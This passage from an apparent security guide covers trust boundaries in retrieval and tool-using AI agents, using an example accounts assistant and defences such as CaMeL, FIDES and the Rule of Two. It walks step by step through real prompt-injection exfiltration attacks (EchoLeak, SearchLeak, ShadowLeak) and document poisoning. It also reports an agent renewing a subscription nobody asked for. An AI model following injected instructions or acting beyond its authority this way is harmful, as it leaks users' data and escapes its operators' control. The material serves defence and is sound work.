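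Under this cautious rule, one outside email can lower the trust level of everything that follows, because answers go back into the context as the conversation continues. Security researchers call this label creep. Xu and colleagues examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that 12–14% of the inputs never reached the output, so the rule labels some outputs more severely than it needs to. Their tool uses attention to identify such inputs. It removed 43.9–65.6% of the false connections while missing about 1% of the real ones, and it let no attack through in a test with an agent. However, the 1% is an average and depends on new calls resembling the ones used to set the tool's threshold. An attacker has good reason to send something unusual, so the cautious rule is still the better choice for a payment.

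An answer based on untrusted text can be trusted more only after it passes a check that the text cannot influence. For example, ordinary code could compare the amount on the invoice with the price in the contract record. Having a second model review the answer would lower the risk, but that model would also be reading the untrusted text.

### A document's path through the application

Every document that contributes to an answer makes several crossings. The table follows one through the accounts assistant.

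| Crossing | Who can write | Who can read | What the software should check | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion: the document enters the store | Suppliers, clerks, the administrator | The import software | Where the document came from and who may add to this collection | A planted document enters with the genuine ones |
| Indexing: software cuts it into passages and gives each a list of numbers | The import software, and anyone who can edit the source file | Holders of the index key | That each passage keeps its document's permissions and origin | Passages lose their permissions, or survive after someone deletes the document |
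| Retrieval: a search selects passages | The clerk, whose question steers the search | The agent software | Whether this clerk may read each passage | The search uses the store's key and ignores who is asking |
| Assembly: passages join the context | Everyone who wrote any part of it | The model and its outside provider | Which sources may appear together | A stranger's text sits beside confidential contracts |
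| Answer: the model produces text | The model, under the influence of every writer | The agent software | Format, links and any values that other software will use | Later stages accept the answer as if the company had written it |
| Display: the clerk's screen shows the answer | The agent software | The clerk, and any server that the page contacts | Links and images, before the browser processes them | An image request carries data to an attacker |
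| Logging: software keeps a record | The agent software, copying text from strangers | Administrators, support staff, perhaps a logging company | Whether those readers may see the original documents | Staff read contracts in the log that they could not open in the store |

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for a stage that accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. Schwarz tested models only through text prompts, so the results don't show how often real applications have this fault, but the term fits the bottom half of the table well. The import software may have checked a stranger's email for viruses, and by the time the email's text reaches the log, people may treat it as the company's own record. If a developer then asks another model to summarise the log, the stranger's text enters that model's context too.

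### Documents that the asker should not see

The accounts assistant's retriever can read every document in the store, so any clerk can reach any contract by asking about it. Dehghantanha compares this fault to an older one in web applications, insecure direct object reference, where a site returns any record whose number a visitor types into the address bar. Instructing the model to keep certain contracts confidential is a weak remedy, because the retriever has already put them in the model's context. The retriever should identify who is asking, look up which documents that person may read now, and search only those.

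Leakage between customers is the same fault on a larger scale. If the accounting vendor hosts assistants for many companies and keeps all their documents in one index, with a company name attached to each passage, a single search that omits the filter on that name could show one company's prices to another. Separate indexes for each customer cost more to run, but a search that omits the filter would then return nothing instead of another company's documents. Caches can also leak data because, as Schwarz points out, stored content can return to processing without a fresh check. If the software matches saved answers by question alone, a clerk who repeats the finance manager's question could receive the finance manager's answer.

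Permission checks are a good defence against a clerk who looks for documents they aren't allowed to read. They do little against an outsider whose text the model follows during the clerk's session, because the clerk is allowed to read the documents the outsider wants.

### Planted documents

An attacker can poison a document store by adding a document for the retriever to find later. The document can do harm without containing an instruction. For example, a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks could lead the assistant to give a clerk the wrong account number, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. According to Dehghantanha, a few planted documents can steer the answers to chosen questions, and the damage stays in the index, perhaps unnoticed until somebody asks about the relevant subject. The attacker needs a way to change the collection, which is easy with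 a public wiki or a mailbox but usually requires an insider when the store is closed.

The document also has to come up in searches. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, worked on this problem while preparing an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. A single passage comes up for only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers wanted copies of the same text spread widely across the index (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

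They first tested whether small changes to a text would change its embedding, the list of numbers a model produces to represent it. They added random characters and swapped letters for similar symbols, such as 5 for s, which they assumed a language model could still read. Then they compared the embeddings of the original and altered text using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The similarity fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. By the same measure, the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" were more alike than the two versions of one text.

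The researchers did not know how Copilot's retriever worked, so they used a simpler method for the attack itself. They wrote one long email with many sections, gave each section a heading on a different office subject, such as staff leave, and repeated the same instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various subjects. Ravia doesn't say how many questions they tried or what share of them retrieved the email, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often. A company can measure the success rate on a copy of its own document store by planting a few harmless marked documents and counting how many ordinary questions return them.

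In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend dividing a document store into tiers by trust and drawing each answer from only one tier. This raises the minimum in the rule above, because an answer drawn only from reviewed contracts can't contain a stranger's instructions. The approach suits questions about company policy, but the accounts assistant has to compare invoices with contracts, so much of its work needs both tiers at once.

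### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack, EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, Aim Labs published it in June, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Ravia gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from public material. It crossed five boundaries:

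1. The email entered the mailbox. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected prompts, but the attackers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through. A better classifier might have caught it. Ravia says that good training data for such classifiers is scarce. (Microsoft has since published more than 370,000 prompts from a contest in which over 800 people attacked an email assistant's defences.)
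2. The email entered the context. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and the retriever returned the email along with internal documents. The attack would have failed here if the retriever had left out mail from outside unless the employee asked for it.
3. The email's instructions reached the internal documents. They told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Markers around the email might have made the model less likely to obey. Processing the email in a separate context, with no internal documents, would have left it nothing to steal.
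4. The information left the model inside a web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers when they had the usual form in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. It overlooked a second form that puts the address on a separate line. Code that interpreted the whole answer first and then deleted every unapproved address would have caught both.
5. The information left the employee's browser. The address belonged to an image, which a browser requests without waiting for a click. A content security policy, which lists the domains that a page may load images from, blocked the attackers' own server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, and this service forwarded the request. Microsoft could have stopped the attack by removing the service from the list or by making it accept only addresses that Microsoft's own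 software had signed.

The email also asked its recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. The result looked like a broken image to the employee. If ordinary software, rather than the model, had listed the retrieved documents, the employee could have seen that an outside email was among them, although the data would already have been leaked.

Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the steps of the EchoLeak attack, but they ran no experiments, and one rating conflicts with their own text. They write that the attack "fails by design" if mail from unknown senders never contributes to answers about internal projects, yet their table marks a similar rule as failing to prevent the final theft. The text is more convincing, provided the rule has no gaps, because an email that never enters the context can't instruct the model.

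Ravia believes no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack, so customers had to rely on Microsoft for all five controls. Customers could still have limited the loss. Microsoft says administrators can use sensitivity labels to control which data Copilot uses, and can stop it from summarising certain labelled files. Microsoft's entry in the GCVE vulnerability record classes EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. This broad category fits both the email that reached the model and the link that reached the browser.

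Under the minimum and maximum rule, Copilot's answer had the trust level of a stranger's email and the secrecy level of the most confidential document in the context. Software that applied the rule would have displayed the answer as plain text, without links or images.

### Links and images after EchoLeak

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack, discovered in February 2024, that also used a link to take data from Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed the fault in July 2024. Amazon responded to a similar problem in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links as hyperlinks.

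Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it responds to such reports by blocking the general class of attack, including variants. Eleven months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on Copilot. Unlike EchoLeak, it began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions as a search query, but the data got out in much the same way. Copilot put an email's subject line into an image address, and the browser sent the request to Bing, which was on the list of approved domains. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft's software converted the answer to harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing it, while the browser loaded images as the words arrived. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the company found no evidence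 of malicious use.

In both attacks, the list contained domains that Microsoft trusted because it owned them. Microsoft should have chosen domains by what their services do, since any service that fetches an address on request can carry data past the policy. Varonis therefore advises companies to check their lists for such services and to sanitize the output before the browser displays any of it.

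Amazon's solution is safer but less convenient, because people want to open the documents that an answer cites. As a compromise, the accounts assistant's software could build each link from the record number of a retrieved document and ignore any address the model writes.

Controls on how output is displayed don't help when data leaves by another route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it in a request to an attacker's web address. The request came from the research service itself, so only the service's operator could have blocked it, and the user's browser and the company's monitoring on the user's computer may have had no trace of it.

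### A shared wiki and a supplier's invoice

An internal wiki that any employee can edit is not trustworthy just because it is inside the network perimeter and only employees can log in. Dehghantanha contrasts hostile material, such as web pages and emails, with "vetted access-controlled corpora". The wiki has access control, but nobody vets what people write. By the minimum rule, a page deserves only as much trust as its least trusted author, who could be any employee, anyone who has stolen an employee's password, or a stranger whose text an employee pasted in.

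Whether there is a trust boundary between the wiki and the assistant therefore depends on what the assistant is asked. Any employee can be trusted to describe how to book a meeting room, but very few should be able to change the account that receives a supplier's money. If the assistant takes bank details from a wiki page, any employee can change that account by editing the page. The company could let the assistant use the wiki for general questions but take payment details only from records the finance manager has approved.

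A trusted supplier's invoice is harder to assess, because the company's trust in the supplier shouldn't extend to everything the invoice might say. The supplier is the right source for what it claims the company owes. It can also choose which bank account it is paid into, but an email giving a new account number is poor evidence that the supplier sent it, because someone may have broken into the supplier's mailbox. A clerk should confirm any change by calling a phone number already on file. Even an honest supplier has no authority to tell the assistant which contracts to read or whom to email.

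The definition still works in both cases if reviewers specify what they trust each source to decide. Giving a whole document a single trust level, as the worked example does, is a simplification, and the safe choice is the lowest level that any part of the document warrants. If that makes the assistant useless, ordinary code can extract the amount owed from the invoice, check that it is a number within the contract price, and pass on only that number.

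## Trust boundaries in agents that use tools

When a retrieval application gives a clerk a wrong answer, someone usually has to act on it before any money moves, but an agent can make a payment without that step. If the accounts assistant writes a tool call, the surrounding software can execute it at once, and the payment scheduler can't detect that the account number came from a stranger's invoice. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the software must validate before running it.

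Agents also make tool calls in sequence, so the result of one call influences the next. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, ran 3,250 attack scenarios against seven models in finance and healthcare settings. Depending on how the tools were connected, attacks that chained several weaknesses succeeded 91–96% of the time, compared with 63–74% for all attacks. The models are old now, but the chaining problem comes from making calls in sequence.

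An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be permitted, so a check on the payment alone could approve the renewal even though nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI suggests that reviewers identify an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision. For the accounts assistant as described so far, that is every payment its token allows.

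### A map of the crossings

Agents add several crossings to those in a retrieval application. The table lists them for the accounts assistant.

| What crosses | From and to | Whose authority is at stake | Where software can enforce a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Outside server to context | The department's, because the text influences calls made with its tokens | On connection, before the text enters the context |
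| Tool call arguments | Context to outside server | The department's, to disclose its data | Between the agent software and the tool |
| Tool results | Mailbox, store or website to context | The department's, for every later call | Before the text reaches the model that chooses tools, and again at the next call |
| Long-term memory | Earlier session to later session | That of whoever uses the assistant later | When the software saves a note and when it loads one |
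| Stored credentials | Credential store to tool | The department's, whoever asked | At the system that holds the money or data |
| Messages between agents | One agent to another | The receiving agent's | At the receiving agent's tools |

An MCP server describes its tools in text, which the agent software usually copies into the context so that the model knows how to use them. The accounting vendor therefore writes part of the assistant's context before a clerk has typed anything. If someone broke into the vendor's server, they could change the description to say that every payment must include the supplier's full contract in the notes field, and the model might comply. The agent software can keep the description that a reviewer approved and refuse to load a different one. OpenAI recommends reviewing such changes because an update may give write access to a connector that could only read data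 when the company approved it.

Even an unchanged description may not match what the code does. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, install "skills" written by strangers. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and an audit of 42,447 skills that found a security weakness in 26.1% of them. Checking descriptions for changes would not catch a skill that was malicious from the start, so the company also has to restrict what the skill's code can access.

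Data leaves through the arguments of tool calls, often without an attacker's help. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included private details that the tool didn't need. For example, a weather service received a street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm" when the city name would have been enough. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the figures to 36–76%. The sample is small and the models date from 2024, but Li and Xu's remedy doesn't rely on the model to leave out private details. A program between the agent and the tool deletes unnecessary details or makes them less specific. On 307 calls, it cut their measure of privacy cost by 81–92% while keeping the arguments valid for the task. The accounts assistant's software could likewise remove everything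 from a payment request except the payee, account number, amount, date and invoice number.

Long-term memory carries text from one session into later ones. Suppose the forged invoice leads the assistant to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. A week later, another clerk's session loads the note, which now looks like the assistant's own record. Qu and colleagues want labels showing where text came from to persist across sessions. The software would then save the note with its source, a stranger's email, and restrict its use accordingly. It should also keep one user's private notes out of another user's session.

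The payment token works for anyone who can get the assistant to use it, which is the confused deputy problem again. OpenAI proposes starting with a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The software exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential limited to one system and one kind of action, and keeps long-lived credentials out of the model's context. For the week's invoices, the credential might allow payments to existing suppliers up to the contract price and expire that evening.

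OpenAI also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The accounting system should therefore enforce the payment limit itself. A limit in the assistant's instructions works only if the model obeys it, and a limit in the agent software doesn't stop someone who steals the token and calls the payment service directly. Stopping the agent may leave its credentials valid, so the security team has to be able to revoke them separately.

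### Messages between agents

Some companies divide the work among several agents, each with different permissions. An agent that reads documents written by outsiders might ask another agent to make a payment. The payment agent would then use its own permissions to act on a request that those documents could have influenced.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with four components in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, a validator decided whether the action was safe, and an executor carried it out on a database of email records. They then replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. With no other check, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When the executor also had to verify each approval's signature and consult a separate policy, the routine still forged approvals,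 but the executor carried out no unsafe actions.

The perfect score shows little about how hard it is to write a good policy, because the policy in the main test contained the correct answer for each of the 60 tasks. A handwritten list of permitted actions did equally well, but the same team wrote both. Their result on signatures is more useful. When the attacker held the signing key, the signature check stopped nothing, and all the protection came from the policy. A valid signature can show that a message came from the holder of a key, but the executor must still check whether the action is allowed.

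In another attack, the experimenters planted a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it rejected 49–59% of the legitimate ones. An attacker could therefore disrupt the company's work without gaining control of anything. A filter that removed claims of prior approval reduced these rejections from 49% to 7%. With the filter, the validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the separate policy still blocked them.

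### The lethal trifecta

Mapping every crossing takes time, and two short rules can identify the most dangerous combinations sooner. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of the following:

1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images controlled by an attacker to reach the model
3. the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data

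An agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and send data out can be used to steal that data. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to obtain the private data and send it to them. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone might have filed, read private code and create pull requests that exposed it. A user can also create this combination by connecting tools from different vendors, and none of those vendors can fix it alone.

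The accounts assistant can read contracts and bank details, strangers can write to its mailbox, and it can send email. Removing the email tool wouldn't entirely prevent leaks, because a payment can carry a short message to the payee. A stranger who was owed a small sum could learn a competitor's price from the payment's reference line.

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it can miss other kinds of damage. Suppose the company builds a smaller agent that reads one invoice at a time and schedules a payment. Because this agent can't read the contracts, the stored bank details or any other invoice, it has no private data worth stealing and doesn't meet the trifecta's conditions. A forged invoice could still lead it to pay a stranger.

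### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and also covers harmful actions. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- **[A]** It reads input that an attacker could have written.
- **[B]** It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **[C]** It can change the state of a system, for example by making a payment, or send information outside.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. The rule applies to the small payment agent because the company's bank account is a sensitive system and a payment changes its state.

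The full accounts assistant also has all three properties, and the company could remove one of them:

- Without [A], the assistant would read mail only from trusted senders. It could no longer handle invoices from new suppliers, and a criminal who had taken over a known supplier's mailbox could still reach it.
- Without [B], it would have no access to the contracts or the company's money, so it couldn't do the job.
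- Without [C], it would read the invoices, compare them with the contracts and prepare the payments, but a person would have to release them.

The third option is the most practical, although its safety depends on how carefully that person checks.

The rule works badly for some agents that have [A] and [C] but no secrets. Meta says a prompt injection in such an agent will have "no meaningful impact". In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. For example, the recruitment bot that people tricked into posting public threats embarrassed its owner even though it held no data worth stealing.

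Meta could reply that the bot also has [B] because the company's public account is a sensitive system. But if "sensitive" covers every system where a bad change would hurt someone, almost any agent that can make an important change has both [B] and [C]. Under the rule, an agent that reads untrusted text could then never change anything important without supervision. Reviewers would be safer using this version, although it is less catchy.

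Long-term memory also undermines the rule, because a new session may load notes from an old one. Reviewers should count the new session as having [A] if any of those notes came from untrusted text. The rule also permits an agent with [B] and [C] to work unsupervised on trusted data, where it could still confuse two suppliers and pay the wrong one. Meta says the rule does not cover such mistakes and that it supplements least privilege but does not replace it.

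### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

The accounts assistant needs all its capabilities. Instead of removing one, developers can control how data moves between them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The table illustrates each design with the accounts assistant.

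| Pattern | How it works | In the accounts assistant | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A clerk asks for unpaid invoices, and the software displays them | The agent can't adapt to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside data | Search for invoices, compare prices, email a summary | Untrusted text can still change the contents of the summary |
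| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Each call returns one invoice's amount | The answers must fit a simple form |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The first model handles an invoice as "document 1" without reading it | The first model can't react to what the text says |
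| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and passes data between them | The program pays only when two amounts match | The developer must anticipate what the program needs |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context once it is no longer needed | A clerk's question becomes a search, and the model sees only the results when it answers | The model may lose useful detail |

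These designs limit the effect of an injection even when the model follows it. For example, a hidden instruction may make the reading model return the wrong amount, but that model has no payment tool. The paper's evidence comes from case studies, so developers still need to test how many tasks a given design can complete.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and its academic collaborators, combines several of these patterns. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay this week's invoice from a printing company if the amount matches the contract. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

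1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, but not the mailbox, and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the contract price, compares the two and schedules a payment if they match.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount as a number. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction, only this model sees it.
3. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program combines values, the result keeps their restrictions.
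4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that people wrote in advance. The policy might require payee account numbers to come from records that the finance manager approved.
5. If the call satisfies the policy, the software executes it. Otherwise, the software blocks the call or asks a person.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a payment or an email to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before anything opened the invoice. The second model, which reads the invoice, might still return a false amount, but the payment goes ahead only if that amount equals the contract price.

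The labels are as important as the separate models. Suppose the planning model wrote a program that paid whatever account number appeared on the invoice. The steps would be in the order the clerk wanted, but the money could still go to a stranger. The policy on payees would block the payment because the number is labeled as coming from the mailbox. Without such a policy, CaMeL would not block it.

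Microsoft's FIDES uses labels more flexibly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes a planner that can choose its next step after each tool call. The software labels every result and stores untrusted ones outside the planner's context, which holds only a variable name for each. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a separate model answer a restricted question about it, such as whether an invoice is overdue. If the planner reads an untrusted result directly, its context takes on the lower trust level, and the software blocks any later call that requires a higher one.

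This applies the minimum rule for mixed contexts and delays its effects. The accounts assistant could look up a contract, ask a yes-or-no question about an invoice and continue working without reading the invoice. But even a yes or no can be harmful if an attacker controls it, so a policy would have to specify which actions may depend on such an answer.

### Security and completed tasks

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested several defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 attack cases and 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work. AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 longer tasks, which often require the agent to follow harmless instructions it finds along the way. An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's stated goal. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

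| Defence | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 61.3% | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (a plan, with a model checking departures from it) | 1.7% | 62.0% | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| PromptArmor (a filter) | 8.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
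| PIGuard (a filter) | 1.2% | 18.8% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| ATrust | 1.2% | 66.8% | 4.4% | 61.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but completed only about half as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent. It completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, probably because its planning model can't act on instructions it isn't allowed to read. Even with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, and no attack under way, CaMeL completed 43% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 90% for the undefended agent.

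These results come from the developers of a competing defence. CaMeL's own developers reported a much smaller loss. In their tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The models and set-up could explain some of the difference between the two sets of results, so a company should measure the loss on its own tasks before deciding that the design is too restrictive. It should also check what the security guarantee covers, since Zhang and Lu found that 0.2% and 0.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL with two other models.

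### A trust boundary that moves

Zhang and Lu think defences cause agents to fail too many tasks by fixing in advance what the agents may trust. Their system, ATrust, starts by trusting only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model trained for this purpose splits the result into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust adds a condensed version of the related pieces to the trusted material, which helps the model judge the next result. For example, a message containing a login code becomes trusted when the agent needs the code to continue.

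Expanding the boundary appears to improve security. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, 3.6% of attacks succeeded against ATrust, compared with 14.0% when it judged everything against the original request alone. The low rate also depended on ATrust's specially trained model. When Zhang and Lu replaced that model, the rate rose to 23.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 35.1% with Qwen3-Coder. ATrust used only 9–16% more tokens than an undefended agent.

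However, relevant text can be false. A forged notice that a supplier has changed banks is highly relevant to paying that supplier, so ATrust might well admit it as trusted, making the agent more likely to pay the wrong account. ATrust could help the accounts assistant find the right invoice, but payee account numbers should still come from approved records.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

Defences are easier to compare when their developers agree on what they are supposed to achieve. Qu and colleagues propose a standard based on compilers. A correct compiler produces a program that does what the source code says, and a secure agent should take actions that reflect what the user meant. They divide this goal, which they call intent-to-execution integrity, into four properties:

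- Instruction integrity: every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user, including any authority the user has delegated to a document.
- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the destinations that its origin and sensitivity allow.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text planted in a document doesn't change the agent's decision.
- Tool integrity: a tool does what its description says and has no hidden effects.

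They define judgment integrity mathematically. If $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the document and $J$ is the agent's decision, then adding any text $\delta$ that doesn't change the correct answer must leave the decision unchanged:

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

For example, a supplier might add a sentence to its bid saying that leading experts consider it the best printer in the country. If the assistant then ranks the bid higher, it has violated judgment integrity, even though the sentence contains no instruction and the assistant makes no unauthorised tool call.

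Qu and colleagues assessed 11 defence systems and found that none protected all four of instructions, data flow, judgment and tools. They rated CaMeL as fully protecting the integrity of instructions and data flow, but not protecting judgment or tools. Judgment is the hardest to protect because an agent comparing bids, for example, has to read them. They based the assessment on the systems' designs rather than on new attacks, so it shows what each system is meant to guarantee, not how well it works.

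They argue that the four properties are sufficient because an agent only reasons, constructs actions and executes them, and the properties protect all three activities. That argument covers attacks but not ordinary mistakes. If the assistant confuses two similarly named suppliers without anyone's interference, it can satisfy all four properties and still pay the wrong one. A company that adopted this standard would still need other controls, such as comparing the supplier's reference number with the one in the contract.

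### The case for better models and filters

Enforcement outside the model takes developers time and can prevent the agent from completing useful tasks. These drawbacks are a reason to rely instead on models that resist prompt injection and filters that remove it. A filter doesn't need a policy for each tool, and a well-trained model might also resist the flattering sentence in the supplier's bid, which CaMeL wouldn't catch. A company that already accepts some losses from fraud could also accept a small failure rate from these defenses.

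The choice of model affects how often attacks succeed. In Zhang and Lu's tests without a defence, 46.7% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o but only 8.3% against the newer Kimi K2.5. The five models they tested didn't include any of the strongest available in autumn 2026, which may resist more attacks. But a newer or more capable model isn't always safer. Qwen3-Coder was released after GPT-4o and had a higher attack success rate, 51.2%. Gasmi and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models were better at detecting threats but also easier to exploit.

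Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. This happened often with PromptArmor and PIGuard on AgentDojo, so agents using them completed fewer tasks under attack than agents using CaMeL.

A low rate on a benchmark also gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is:

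$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At Kimi K2.5's rate of 8.3%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not fully true in practice, and the company might notice a flood of strange invoices. But an email costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker can improve each version. Willison therefore considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

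### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but earlier tests had often used a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted each attack to the defence's responses, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

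These figures show what determined attackers can do with many attempts and useful feedback. They can't be used to predict what share of the malicious emails in an ordinary mailbox will succeed. Someone attacking the accounts assistant may never learn why a malicious invoice failed, but if the assistant is a commercial product, they can buy a copy and practise on it.

The 12 defences relied on special instructions, additional training, filters or hidden checks. One was PIGuard, which let through only 1.2% of the fixed AgentDojo attacks in Zhang and Lu's test with GPT-4o. The study didn't include CaMeL or FIDES, so it doesn't show how well either would withstand the same effort. Better wording helps an attacker less against those two systems, because their rules on tool calls apply even when a model has been fooled. Looking for a missing policy or a fault in the interpreter would be more promising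 for the attacker.

Zhang and Lu also tried adaptive attacks on ATrust, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn. An automated method for rewriting the attacks raised the success rate from 3.6% to 8.3%. Adding a single sentence that claimed all the following sources were trusted and useful more than tripled the original rate, to 12.1%. Both rates are far below the undefended agent's 50.2%, but independent attackers with more time would probably find more effective attacks.

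These results support using trained models and filters as additional protection, but not as the only barrier between a stranger and the company's bank account. OpenAI similarly says that a review model can recommend escalation but should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

### What the accounts assistant would lose

The effort that enforcement takes depends heavily on the agent's task. Paying the week's invoices is fairly predictable, so a planning model can write the steps in advance and ordinary code can check each payment. The company would have to keep its supplier records up to date and write a policy for every tool. Qu and colleagues note that writing these policies becomes impractical when an agent uses many tools from outside developers, but the accounts assistant has only four.

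Other requests would be harder. A supplier might write that an invoice was wrong and that the corrected version is on its website, behind a new login page. An assistant that had to plan every step before opening the email couldn't follow these directions. The company could let the assistant read the email and visit the website in a separate session, with no access to contracts or payments. The assistant would then return the corrected amount for ordinary code to check. This would take more work to build, and some requests would still go back to the clerk.

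Willison points out that protective designs of this kind are for application developers and do little for people who connect tools themselves. If a clerk can add a new MCP server to the assistant, the company's existing policies may not cover what the new tool can do. The administrator should therefore approve each connection and block the new tool until someone has written a policy for it.

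## Which actions count as high-impact

A high-impact action is one that, if wrong, would cause harm that is large, affects other people or can't be undone. The accounts assistant may make dozens of tool calls to process a week's invoices, and most would do little damage even if the model had completely misunderstood the clerk. Nobody can check every call carefully, so the company has to decide which ones to hold for a person to approve. It can consider whether the action can be undone, whether it affects people outside the company, how much it affects and whose authority it uses.

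People easily overestimate how much they can undo. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), something can be restored exactly only if someone recorded its earlier state in full, whoever is responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to a supplier's bank details could meet the first two conditions but fail the third if a payment has already gone out, because restoring the old number won't recover it.

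*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agents' harmful actions on a seven-level scale. An action that reaches another party ranks above an irreversible one that affects only the user, and giving someone new access ranks higher still. This is a sensible default, but the scale doesn't account for quantity, so a one-line email to a stranger would rank above permanently deleting the user's entire archive. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should act without a check, accounts for quantity by adjusting each tool's basic severity for the number of records, the amount of money and how hard the action is to reverse.

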